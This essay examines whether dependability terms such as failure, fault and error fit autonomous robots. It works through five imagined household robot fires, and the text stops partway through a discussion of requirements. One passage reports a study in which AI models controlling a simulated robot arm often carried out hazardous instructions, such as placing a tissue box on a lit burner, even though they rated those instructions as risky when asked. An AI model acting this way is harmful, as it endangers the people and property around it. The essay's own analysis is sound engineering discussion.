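# Failure, fault, defect, disturbance and malfunction: do the terms of dependability still fit autonomous robots?

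## Five ways a household robot can start a fire

Dependability engineering studies whether people can rely on a system to do its work. Engineers in the field describe problems using the terms failure, fault, error, defect, disturbance and malfunction. Most of these terms compare a system with its written specification or with what its designers intended. They work well for a machine with a broken part, but less well for a household robot that follows its specification exactly and starts a kitchen fire while clearing a table.

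Engineers who agree on the facts of such a fire can still disagree about whether anything failed. One concludes that the robot worked because it met every line of its specification. Another calls the fire a failure anyway, because no buyer wants a kitchen robot that starts fires. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* calls "failure" a contestable word for similar reasons, because what counts depends on the surroundings, on what people demand of the robot and on how its users see it. Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues ran four workshops in 2023 with nine robotics experts and sixteen members of the public. In part of each workshop, participants worked on what failure would mean for an imagined dishwasher robot.

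The dependability field does not use its own terms uniformly. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted" and count safety among its attributes. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "ability to perform as and when required" and includes safety only in some cases. Individual terms vary more. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns that failure, error and fault have no consistent meaning across standards. In the software vocabulary she follows, a fault is the manifestation of an error, whereas Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error. Two investigators who agree on every event in a fire could therefore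 write reports that seem to contradict each other.

### What makes a robot autonomous

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising or controlling it, but adds that the boundary is not sharp. For instance, a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator chooses the destination. The paper's scale has seven levels. At the lowest, the operator does everything. At intermediate levels, the machine does more of the work while a person stays ready to step in. At "high autonomy", the machine can perform all its planned functions under certain circumstances, such as within a certain area, and the operator may leave it alone. Full autonomy removes that restriction. The robot in the fires below has high autonomy because it works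 within one home and its owner can give it an instruction and go out.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids obstacles by itself has less scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the household's day. Scope affects the risk of fire. A robot that only vacuums has no reason to use a hob, but one that irons, clears tables and moves heaters will handle many of the things in a home that can burn.

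A machine that works without human help is not necessarily autonomous. A kettle that shuts off when the water boils needs no one's help, but the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who have to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe, treats it as automatic. The York researchers expect the word "autonomous" where the environment is open, the range of options is very large, and there is real uncertainty about the situation or about what to do. A lived-in kitchen meets all three conditions. ISO's vocabulary for robots, *Robotics* (2021), ties autonomy to "intended tasks", which a robot performs based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. That definition covers the task of warming a room, but leaves open whether the steps a robot devises along the way also count as intended tasks.

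### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is something people want to be true in the world, for example that nothing in the house catches fire. A specification is a written description of what the robot must do to meet the requirement, for example "switch the iron off before leaving the ironing board". The implementation is what engineers build to satisfy the specification, including the code, the arm and the fingers that press the switch.

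A robot has no sensor for "nothing catches fire", which is the main reason to distinguish requirements from specifications. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, takes this point from the software engineer Michael Jackson. A specification can mention only what the machine can sense or do at its boundary with the world, while requirements mostly concern things beyond that boundary. Facts about the surroundings, which Easterbrook calls domain properties, have to connect the two. For the iron, the domain property is that an iron without power cools before it burns anything. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a 1997 paper by Jackson and Pamela Zave, uses grammar to separate domain knowledge from requirements and specifications. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain knowledge describes how things are with or without the machine.

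If an assumption about the surroundings is false, the robot can meet its specification and still miss the requirement. An iron lying face down on a shirt may scorch it even after the power goes off. Easterbrook illustrates this with an airliner example, also taken from Jackson. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense that directly, so the specification refers to pulses from wheel sensors, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In Warsaw on 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook counts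 the missing reverse thrust and spoilers as a major cause among several.

Easterbrook notes that many authors, and the IEEE's 1998 standard on requirements, treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains. By that definition, the robot that burnt the kitchen met its requirements if it met its specification, though I doubt the kitchen's owner would accept this.

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. To verify the ironing rule, testers have the robot iron a few hundred shirts and look at the switch each time. To validate it, they have to consider whether switching the iron off is enough, and someone has to think of the iron lying face down. Easterbrook draws the line slightly differently. He counts comparing the specification with the stated requirements as verification, and reserves validation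 for checking whether people have found all the requirements and domain properties that matter. He holds that checking a program against a precise specification can be objective and might even be automated, but that validation is always subjective, because people may disagree about what the world is like or what they want. Nobody can be certain that validation is complete, since there may be conditions nobody has considered, such as his example of mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and turn the wheels during the flight.

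### Hazard, harm and risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A burnt kitchen is therefore harm even if nobody was hurt. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a lit hob or a charged battery. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A candle under a curtain is the same hazard as a candle in an empty bath, but the risk is much greater.

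York's glossary defines a hazard more narrowly, as a condition of a system that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions. By that definition a lit hob alone hardly qualifies, though a robot standing over it with a towel does. The broader sense is enough for the five cases.

In the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, though the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. According to Khlaaf, safety engineers have to consider the harm a system can do while meeting its specification, as well as the harm it can do by failing to meet it.

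### The five fires

All five fires happen in the same large kitchen, which has a hob, a table, an ironing board, a portable heater and a curtained window. The robot has a wheeled base, an arm, a camera, a heat sensor, a battery and a planner, which is the software that turns an instruction into a sequence of movements. Each time, the owner is out, the kitchen burns and nobody is hurt. The specification differs in important ways between some versions.

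In case 1, the robot is idle on its charger when the layer that separates the electrodes in one battery cell gives way. The cell short-circuits, heats up and ignites, with no involvement from the software.

In the second case, the robot is ironing. Its specification requires it to switch the iron off before leaving the board. The programmer included that step for the end of the ironing but forgot it for when the robot goes to fetch another shirt. When the robot does so, the iron stays on and the board catches fire.

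In case 3, the robot is tidying up with a towel in its gripper. The specification forbids laying cloth on a hot hob, and the code applies the rule by checking the heat sensor first. Low sun through the window swamps the sensor, which returns the value for a cold surface, so the robot lays the towel on the hot hob.

In case 4, the sun is not shining on the sensor, every part works, and the robot correctly detects that the hob is hot. This version of the specification has no rule about hot surfaces. The owner has told the robot to clear the table, and the specification requires it to move whatever is there to the nearest flat surface with room. That surface is the hob, so the robot puts the towel there.

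In case 5, the owner has told the robot to warm the room fast. The rule against laying cloth on a hot hob is back in the specification, and the robot obeys it. The robot is allowed to move light objects and switch appliances on, but it has no set procedure for warming a room, so its planner searches for the sequence of movements that should do it soonest. Cold air comes in at the window, and the planner estimates that the room will warm fastest with the heater there. The robot pushes the heater against the curtains and turns it up full. Before the robot went on sale, its designers listed the actions they expected of it and examined each for danger, but they did not list this one.

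Published hazard analyses suggest that designers could miss hazards like those in cases 4 and 5, obvious as hot surfaces and curtains may seem. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, reviewed published analyses of service robots and found that several considered only the robot's assigned task. For a robot that helps people stand up and walk, the published results included no hazards from unrelated things that might be in the same room. Dogramadzi and colleagues call encounters with such things "non-mission interactions" and suggest that they may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to deal with. They developed a method for finding more of them, but concede that no one can formally guarantee a complete list of hazards, because neither the environment nor the operating time has a fixed limit. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid add that hazards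 can also arise because a machine that decides for itself may lack a human operator's understanding of the real world.

More recent evidence close to case 4 comes from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put twelve AI models that take in images and text in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. One instruction was to place a tissue box on a stove with the burner lit. The models' standing instructions did not mention safety, much as the specification in case 4 does not mention hot surfaces. The models brought about the dangerous arrangement in 37.4% of runs, and in 49.7% of those where the request sounded ordinary and only the image showed the danger. The simulator has no heat or fire, so "harm" in the fire scenes means only that, say, the box came to rest on the lit burner. The scenes also left the models no safe way to comply, whereas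 the robot with the towel in case 4 could have used another surface.

Chang and colleagues also had the models assess whether each instruction would be risky, without giving them control of the arm. Ten of the twelve rated more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky, yet only two refused in more than 70% of runs when they controlled the arm. A robot like the one in case 4 might well have rated the towel on the hob as dangerous if prompted to assess it.

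## Failure: a departure from the specification or from the purpose

Whether the robot in case 4 failed depends on whether engineers compare its behaviour with its written specification or with its purpose. The main reference works differ on which to use, and some mix the two in a single sentence.

### Published definitions

In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, a system's function is what people intend it to do, and its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is the event in which service stops being correct. A functional specification describes the function, but the description can be wrong, so service can fail either by violating the specification or by meeting one that describes the function badly.

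Jean-Claude Laprie, one of the taxonomy's four authors, had earlier used a stricter definition, which the software company Squoring reproduces in its glossary. It says that a system fails when its service "no longer complies with the specifications", where the specifications are an agreed description of what people expect of the system. The robot in case 4 did not fail by this older definition, but it did by the newer one, since nobody intended it to burn the kitchen.

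In the 2004 taxonomy, a failure is the moment when service goes from correct to incorrect, and it may come before any harm. The robot in case 2 fails when it rolls away from the ironing board with the iron still on. If the owner came home a minute later and switched the iron off, there would be no fire, but the robot would still have failed.

Electropedia's *failure* (2015), part of the IEC's vocabulary, gives the definition "loss of ability to perform as required". According to Electropedia's *required function* (2015), a function may be required even if nobody has stated it, provided the purchaser would be entitled to expect it, and required functions include what the item must not do. A buyer is surely entitled to expect that a robot clearing a table will not set fire to the house. "Loss" is harder to apply, because a robot with no rule about hot surfaces never had the ability to avoid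 them. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) covers this condition, since it includes an inability to perform as required that results from a deficient specification or design. Read literally, these entries mean that the robot in case 4 was faulty from the day it left the factory but never failed.

The software and systems vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines failure by both purpose and specification. In the 2009 edition, which SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)* quotes, a failure is an event in which a system or component "does not perform a required function within specified limits". The function may be unwritten, but the limits come from a specification. SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, also lists a definition from the International Council on Systems Engineering that depends on the specification alone, under which an item fails when any part of it "does not perform as required by its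 specification". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines failure more broadly. Its 2010 edition, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, includes operation "in any way other than as required" as well as the end of an ability, which removes the difficulty with "loss".

Control engineers use the word more narrowly. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* (1997), a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves "failure" for cases in which a system, working in the conditions set for it, permanently stops being able to do something required of it. An intermittent irregularity is a malfunction. Of the five fires, only case 1 is clearly a failure in this sense, because the burnt cell will never work again. The heat sensor in case 3 recovers when the sun moves, and the robots in the other three cases could have done the same thing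 again the next day if they had survived the fire. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated driving that cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, does not require permanence, but it does require that a fault end some intended behaviour. Case 5 does not meet that requirement, because the robot was still warming the room as intended when the curtains caught fire.

In everyday speech, "failure" often means that something broke. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a philosophical study of how engineers use the word, calls this material failure and distinguishes it from failure of function and failure to meet a specification. He finds an early version of the contrast in the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law code, which has one law for a builder whose house collapses and another for a shipbuilder whose boat is not watertight. Engineers can slip from one notion to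 another without saying so. Del Frate cites an investigation of car seat belts that described the push-buttons as failed although they still functioned. The battery cell broke in case 1, but nothing broke before the fire in cases 2 to 5, which may be why some people hesitate to say that the robot failed in those cases.

### Three sets of behaviour

The two main readings of failure are easier to compare using three sets, all drawn from the behaviours open to a robot. A behaviour here includes its circumstances, so laying a towel on a cold hob and laying it on a hot one are different behaviours. P contains the behaviours the robot produces, S those its specification permits, and A those the people concerned would accept.

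Under the specification reading, the robot fails when it produces a behaviour outside S. A textbook chapter on software testing, O'Reilly's *Failures, Errors, and Faults*, defines a program's failure as behaviour that contradicts the claim that the program is correct with respect to a given specification. Under the purpose reading, the robot fails when it produces a behaviour outside A. The University of Ottawa's software engineering glossary entry *failure* (2001) defines failure as "an unacceptable behaviour exhibited by a system" and allows the violated requirement to be implicit.

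If S lies entirely inside A, a robot that keeps to its specification cannot do anything unacceptable, so testers need only compare P with S. If any part of S lies outside A, the specification is incomplete, and a robot built to it can pass every test and still do something unacceptable, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

| Fire | Does the specification permit the behaviour? | Would people accept it? | Failure by which reading? |
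|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Battery cell ignites | No | No | Both |
| 2. Robot leaves the iron on | No | No | Both |
| 3. Towel on hot hob, sensor swamped by sun | No | No | Both |
| 4. Towel on hot hob, no rule against it | Yes | No | Purpose only |
| 5. Heater against the curtains | Yes | No | Purpose only |

The entry for case 1 assumes that the specification requires the robot to stand ready on its charger, which a burning robot cannot do.

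The entry for case 3 depends on the wording of one line in the specification. The line forbids laying cloth on a hot hob, and the robot did that. If the rule were limited to what the robot can sense, it would be worded "do not lay cloth on the hob when the heat sensor reads hot". The robot would have obeyed that rule, because the sensor read cold. The same fire would then fall in the part of S outside A, and it would be a failure only on the purpose reading.

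Cases 4 and 5 both fall in that part, but they call for different repairs. In case 4, the specification required the dangerous move. The hob was the nearest flat surface with room, so carrying the towel to the ironing board instead would have broken the specification. No behaviour open to the robot was in both S and A, so only a change to the specification would help. In case 5, the specification permitted plenty of acceptable ways to warm the room, such as putting the heater in the middle of the floor, but the planner picked an unacceptable one. A better planner could have prevented that fire with the specification unchanged.

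A behaviour can also be acceptable but forbidden. Suppose the robot unplugs the iron and walks away from the ironing board without touching the switch. It has broken the rule to switch the iron off, but the iron still cools. This is a failure under the specification reading but not under the purpose reading.

### "It met its specification, therefore it did not fail"

After a fire like case 4 or case 5, the maker has an obvious defence: the robot met its specification, therefore it did not fail. The argument needs three premises:

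1. The robot's behaviour complied with its specification.
2. Service that complies with the specification is correct service.
3. A failure is a departure from correct service.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, and both readings can accept the third.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which document counts as the specification. Avižienis and colleagues describe a dependability and security specification alongside the functional one. It states how often and how severely service may fail, which kinds of fault the designers expect and what environment the system will work in. It may also require safeguards against dangerous conditions. If the maker has such a specification and it forbids starting fires, the first premise is false even in cases 4 and 5.

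Avižienis and colleagues reject the second premise, which is the one in dispute. They deliberately defined failure by the function, not by the description of the function in the specification. Service may therefore comply with the specification and still be unacceptable to users. The failure then reveals what they call a specification fault, which may be an omission or a wrong statement, such as an unwarranted assumption. The second premise holds only if the set S lies inside the set A, and the fire is strong evidence that it does not.

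A defender can make the second premise true by defining correct service as whatever the specification permits, as Laprie's older wording did. This definition is practical because testers need a criterion they can apply before anyone gets hurt, and a supplier who signs a contract wants to know what would breach it. But "it did not fail" then means only "it complied", which repeats the first premise. It doesn't show whether the robot was safe or whether its makers did their work well. If a specification permitted every possible behaviour, no robot built to it could fail in this sense, and the absence of failure would give buyers no assurance.

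### Whose purpose counts

The purpose reading also has difficulties, because the owner, the maker and the neighbour may want different things from the same robot, so each has a different set A. An owner may be happy for the robot to run the washing machine at three in the morning, while the neighbour downstairs is not. Del Frate describes a related change across engineering. Engineers once dealt mainly with technical performance, but people now also expect them to consider a product's social and environmental effects. The idea of failure has therefore widened from the concerns of one customer to those of many stakeholders.

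The 2004 taxonomy covers part of this. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure inconsistent when some users perceive correct service while others perceive incorrect service. The neighbour is not a user in their sense, because the robot provides her with no service. However, their definition of safety covers her, since it requires the absence of catastrophic consequences for the environment as well as for users.

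The other difficulty is that, as Avižienis and colleagues concede, people may recognise a failure of this kind only after it has occurred, for instance through its consequences, and that failures "can be subjective and disputable". A critic may object that anything unwelcome could then count as a failure. The Ottawa glossary is partly open to this objection, since one of its examples of failure is a user who has trouble finding the online help. If so, an owner who dislikes the way the robot folds towels could report a failure, and designers could not know in advance what to avoid.

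The best reply is that people can discover a failure late without having changed their standards. Perhaps nobody had thought about the towel and the hob before the fire in case 4, but if someone had described that behaviour to the owner, the maker and the neighbour beforehand, all three would have called it unacceptable. The IEC's phrase about what a purchaser would be "entitled to expect" sets a similar limit, because people can be disappointed without having been entitled to anything better. The complaint about folding does not meet that test unless the maker promised a particular fold.

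This reply does not settle every case. Suppose the robot in case 5 had put the heater somewhere safe but run it at full power all day, at great expense. The owner had asked for a warm room fast and had not mentioned money. She might say that any sensible robot would have turned the heater down once the room was warm, and the maker might say that it followed her instruction. When people's standards differ like this, someone has to decide which standard applies. The actual fires in cases 4 and 5 are easier to judge because nobody with a stake in the robot would accept them.

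Brian Randell, another of the taxonomy's authors, argues in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* (2008) that failure involves three systems: the system itself, the environment it acts on, and a "judgemental system" that determines whether a given activity is a failure. The judge may be a circuit that detects failures as they happen, a person holding a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry. Different judges may disagree, and the same judge may later reach a different verdict. A judge can also fail, as judged by a higher system. Randell later added, in a message quoted in Morgan's *Program Specification* (2020), that the environment is sometimes also the judge. An owner who lives with the robot and complains about it would be both.

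Randell's account weakens the objection, because someone must also judge whether a robot meets its specification, although this leaves less room for opinion than judging by the purpose. An engineer who compares the robot with its specification has to decide which document counts and what its words mean, and the two wordings of the rule in case 3 lead to opposite verdicts. Randell also notes that a specification can define correct functioning only if it exists and is complete, accurate and agreed, and that it is often "part of the problem".

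### Whether software can fail

Some engineers hold that software cannot fail. In March 2015, members of a mailing list for system safety engineers argued about this for several days. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University started the discussion by objecting to the claim, which he had first heard 25 years earlier.

Tudor (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, defended the claim by comparing software with an aircraft wing. A wing with a hidden flaw may carry the same loads for years until enough stress builds up to break it, so engineers can measure a mean time between failures. Software does not wear out. A bug causes the same unexpected behaviour every time circumstances trigger it, and if they never do, the program always works as expected. Tudor concluded that "the software does not fail, the system does", and that talking about the reliability of software makes no sense.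 Earlier that day, Tudor had blamed the design, which in Ladkin's example did not meet the specification.

Ladkin (2015), in the same thread, answered that the 2004 taxonomy gives clear meanings to software failure, software fault and software error. In the taxonomy, each component of a system is also a system with a service to deliver. If a program has to switch the iron off before the robot leaves the ironing board, it fails when the robot leaves while the iron is still on, even though nothing has worn out. Ladkin granted that the taxonomy does not determine how to measure software reliability. When another member pointed out that the two key aerospace standards for safety assessment use terms inconsistent with the taxonomy, Ladkin agreed and said that aerospace engineers and computer scientists should know each other's vocabulary.

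The IEC's vocabulary has entries that support both sides. Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), in the part on dependability, defines the term as a failure that is a manifestation of a dormant software fault, and a note adds that the failure will recur until someone removes the fault. This entry fits case 2 exactly. Electropedia's *failure* (2020), in the part on lighting, defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note excludes items that consist only of software.

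Ladkin and Tudor also disagreed about whether engineers can give software a failure rate. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering who sided with Ladkin, accepted that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will arise, he argued, so the failures are still random in time and engineers can describe them with probabilities. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied that this shows only that the world is messy, not that the software executes randomly. Ladkin noted that the standards for large civil aircraft and IEC 61508 limit the rate of dangerous failures in equipment that software largely controls. In his view, such limits inevitably place similar demands on the software.

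Seven years later, Tudor was more willing to apply the word "failure" to software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think it reasonable to say that each run of a program ends in success or failure, and write that complex electronic hardware can "fail in very similar ways to software". They object to the assumption, made in many reliability models, that the probability of success is the same on every run, and give examples where it is not. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and go wrong on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

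Ladkin has the better case on the word itself. Tudor's argument shows that software fails for different reasons from a wing, which is a poor reason to deny that it fails. Tudor's slogan suits cases 4 and 5 on the purpose reading, since the program did what its specification allowed and the robot as a whole failed. His claim that the same circumstances always produce the same behaviour may not hold for some robots. In identical rooms, a planner that searches partly at random could put the heater by the curtains one day and in the middle of the floor the next. Littlewood's argument would still apply to such a planner, because it depends only on the failures being unpredictable.

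The statistical dispute matters more to anyone trying to show that a household robot is safe. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ takes about 4.6/λ hours without a dangerous failure, the point at which that probability falls to 1%. For a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the table in IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reprint therefore requires 46 million hours, or about 5,250 years. A maker could collect that many hours in a year from 5,250 robots, one per home. Daniels and Tudor would object that running many copies for a short time is not the same as running one copy for a long time, that the conditions of use must be identical, and that any change to the software restarts the count unless the maker can justify keeping the old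 data. Homes differ, and a maker may well want to update its robots during the year.

The result also depends on what the maker counts as a failure. A fleet of robots with the specification from case 4 might lay towels on hot hobs every week. If a failure is a departure from the specification, the maker could still report 46 million hours without one, because the specification permits this.

### Where the word needs a judge

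In cases 1 and 2, engineers can use "failure" with little dispute, and a machine could determine whether one has occurred. A circuit can detect that a battery cell is overheating, and a monitor can check whether the iron is on while the robot is away from the board. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "signalled" when a mechanism inside the system detects it and warns the user. Case 3 is harder for a machine because a monitor that relied on the same heat sensor would also register the hob as cold. A different kind of sensor could reveal the conflict.

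In cases 4 and 5, a monitor that compares the robot's behaviour with its specification would detect no failure. Detecting these failures requires a judge with some idea of what people would accept. Before moving the towel, a robot might consult an AI model like those that Chang and colleagues tested, but the model could also be wrong, and people would have to decide how far to trust it.

After a fire, the judges are human investigators. Randell warns that a judge working after the event may have incomplete evidence of what happened and why. The fire may also have destroyed the robot's records. Even with perfect records, an investigator who calls case 4 or case 5 a failure has to explain whose expectations the robot did not meet and why those people were entitled to them. In case 2, the investigator only has to cite the rule about the iron.

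## Fault and error: whether a missing rule can be a cause

Engineers usually explain a fire by naming the fault that caused it. In case 2 the fault is easy to identify, because the programmer forgot a step that the specification required. In case 4 the programmer forgot nothing, and the obvious candidate is a missing rule about hot surfaces. Some engineers would call this omission a fault. Others would object that a specification leaves out countless rules, and that nobody singled out this one until after the fire.

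### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and an error as the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. The total state includes computation, communication, stored information, the connections between parts and their physical condition, so an error can be a wrong value in memory or an overheating battery cell. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

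Suppose the layer between the electrodes in case 1 left the factory with a thin spot. The thin spot is a dormant fault while the layer holds. When the layer gives way, the fault becomes active, and the short circuit and rising heat are the error. The robot fails when it can no longer stand ready on its charger. Investigators could also start the chain earlier or later, because each component is itself a system that can fail. The layer's failure to insulate is a fault in the cell, and the cell's failure, when it ignites, is a fault in the robot.

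In case 2, the fault is the missing step in the program. It stays dormant while the robot irons a single shirt, and an owner who never asks for more than one at a time may never activate it. With two shirts, the program reaches the point where the step should be and starts a trip to fetch the next shirt while the iron is on. The error is this state, in which the robot is about to leave a hot iron, and the failure follows when the robot rolls away.

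An error does not always lead to a failure. If a fuse blows while the robot is still turning from the board, the iron loses power and there is no failure. Anderson (2011), in *Specification-Based Testing*, gives the example of a programmer who forgets to release memory that an ordinary program no longer needs. Running the faulty code once leaves a little memory unusable, which is an error but may never cause a failure. Running it often enough uses up the memory.

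Dormancy is harder to define than these examples suggest. Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, concludes in *Qualifications of Instruction Sequence Failures, Faults and Defects* (2021) that the dormant fault "seems to admit no convincing intuition". One difficulty is deciding which part of a program is faulty before anything has gone wrong.

The fault in case 2 is a missing step, and hardly anyone would deny that it caused the fire. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such causes. They divide human-made faults into commission faults, which are wrong actions, and omission faults, which are the absence of actions "when actions should be performed". In case 2, the specification requires the missing step. Case 4 is harder because no document requires the rule about hot surfaces.

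### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. That would give 256 combinations, but many make no sense, such as a natural fault with human intent behind it. They identify 31 likely combinations and gather them into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults that affect hardware, and interaction faults that come from outside the system during use.

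The table below applies the eight viewpoints to the thin battery layer, the missing program step and the missing rule.

| Viewpoint | Case 1: thin layer | Case 2: missing step | Case 4: missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development or operation | Development | Development | Development |
| Internal or external | Internal | Internal | Internal |
| Natural or human-made | Natural | Human-made | Human-made |
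| Hardware or software | Hardware | Software | Software, if that includes the specification |
| Malicious or not | Does not apply | Not malicious | Not malicious |
| Deliberate or not | Does not apply | Not deliberate | Not deliberate, if nobody considered the rule |
| Accident or incompetence | Does not apply | Depends on the programmer | Depends on who wrote the specification |
| Permanent or transient | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |

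Cases 2 and 4 can fall into the same class, because none of the eight viewpoints separates a fault in the code from a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues discuss specification faults in their account of failures, where they divide them into omissions and commissions. Commissions include misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing mistakes. The missing rule in case 4 is an omission. If the specification had listed the hob as a safe place for laundry, that would have been a commission.

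A much shorter list, in *Fault Tolerance* by Wupper, Meijer and colleagues, does make the distinction. It has four causes of faults: a wrong specification, an incorrect blueprint, incorrect assembly and faulty parts. Case 1 involves a faulty part, case 2 an incorrect blueprint and case 4 a wrong specification.

The viewpoints on intent and competence matter more for blame. Suppose the designers in case 4 had discussed a rule about hot surfaces and dropped it because checking for heat slowed the robot down. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a deliberate fault without malice, which usually results from a trade-off. They note that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after a failure. If the harm is serious, they expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to judge whether the people responsible were competent.

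### Systematic faults and command faults

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which occur at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documents can remove that cause. The standard gives human error in the safety requirements specification as an example of such a cause, so under its definition a mistake in a document can cause a failure.

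Suppose we replace the burnt robot with an identical one. After case 1, the new robot would probably stand on its charger for years without trouble. After case 2 or case 4, it would start the same fire as soon as the same situation arose, because it would have the same systematic fault. The fault in case 1 would also be systematic if the designers had put the battery where heat from the charger weakened every cell.

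Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures from records of similar parts. IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed ways of working, such as reviews and tests, to guard against systematic faults. A maker could therefore calculate a very low rate of dangerous hardware failures for the robot in case 4, and the missing rule would not affect that figure.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through its possible causes. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "command fault" for cases where a component operates properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, often because it has received a wrong signal. For example, a relay has a command fault if it closes too early because another device energised it, even though nothing is wrong with the relay.

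The arm in case 4 fits this description, since it carried out its orders exactly and put the towel in the wrong place. An analyst would next look at the planner that gave the orders. But the planner had accurate readings and applied the placement rule correctly, so the analyst must go on to the specification and the people who wrote it. In case 2, the search can stop at the program, which lacks a step that its specification required. A command fault explains how a fire can start when every part works, but in case 4 that fault originates outside the machine.

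### Looking for the error in case 4

If the missing rule is a fault, there should be an error somewhere between it and the fire. In case 3, the error is easy to find, because the robot has stored "cold" for a hob that is hot. In case 4, the robot's stored information about the kitchen is correct. The hob is hot, the towel is in the gripper, and the hob is the nearest flat surface with room.

The best candidate for the error is the robot's plan. Once the planner has chosen the hob as the destination, the robot's state includes a plan that will put the towel on a hot surface. An error is defined as part of the state that may lead to a failure, so the plan can qualify even if all the stored information is true. The plan also exists for a moment before the towel lands, so a person or program that inspected it could still stop the robot.

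On this definition alone, almost anything could be an error, including the robot's accurate map and the charged battery that powered the arm, since both contributed to the fire. Avižienis and colleagues also describe an error more narrowly, as a deviation from the correct service state, which helps to exclude these. A robot that cleared the table safely could have had the same map and charge, but it would have had a different destination for the towel.

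This comparison uses a robot that does what people want. If we instead use a robot built perfectly to the specification in case 4, the plan contains no error, because that robot would also have chosen the hob. The disagreement over whether failure depends on function or on the specification therefore also applies to error, one step earlier in the chain.

Treating the robot's plan as the error keeps the error separate from the fault, which is the lack of any rule connecting cloth, heat and fire. The fault can then stay dormant for months while the hob is cold or the ironing board is nearer. Some engineers might prefer to call the missing rule the error, but then it would be both the fault and the error, and it could never be dormant, because the robot lacks the rule all the time.

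### Where the omission lies

If the fault in case 4 is an omission, investigators still have to say what somebody left out. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, holds that a specification should give programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. By that standard, whoever wrote the specification in case 4, rather than the programmer, had to know about hobs and turn that knowledge into instructions.

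Jackson and Pamela Zave set out how the pieces should fit together in their 1997 paper on requirements. People often write the relation as

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". For it to be of use, K has to be true, the machine has to be able to satisfy S, and the two must not contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

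In case 4, R is "nothing catches fire when the robot clears the table" and S is "move each thing on the table to the nearest flat surface with room". The relation can go wrong in three places.

Suppose K includes the assumption that things in a kitchen do not catch fire from resting on a flat surface. The robot puts everything on a flat surface, so under this assumption nothing it puts down catches fire. If carrying the things is also safe, R follows. The reasoning is valid, but K is false whenever the hob is hot. The Warsaw landing went wrong in the same way, because the wheels did not turn as the designers had assumed. One repair is to make the assumption true, perhaps with a device that switches off the hob before the robot starts work.

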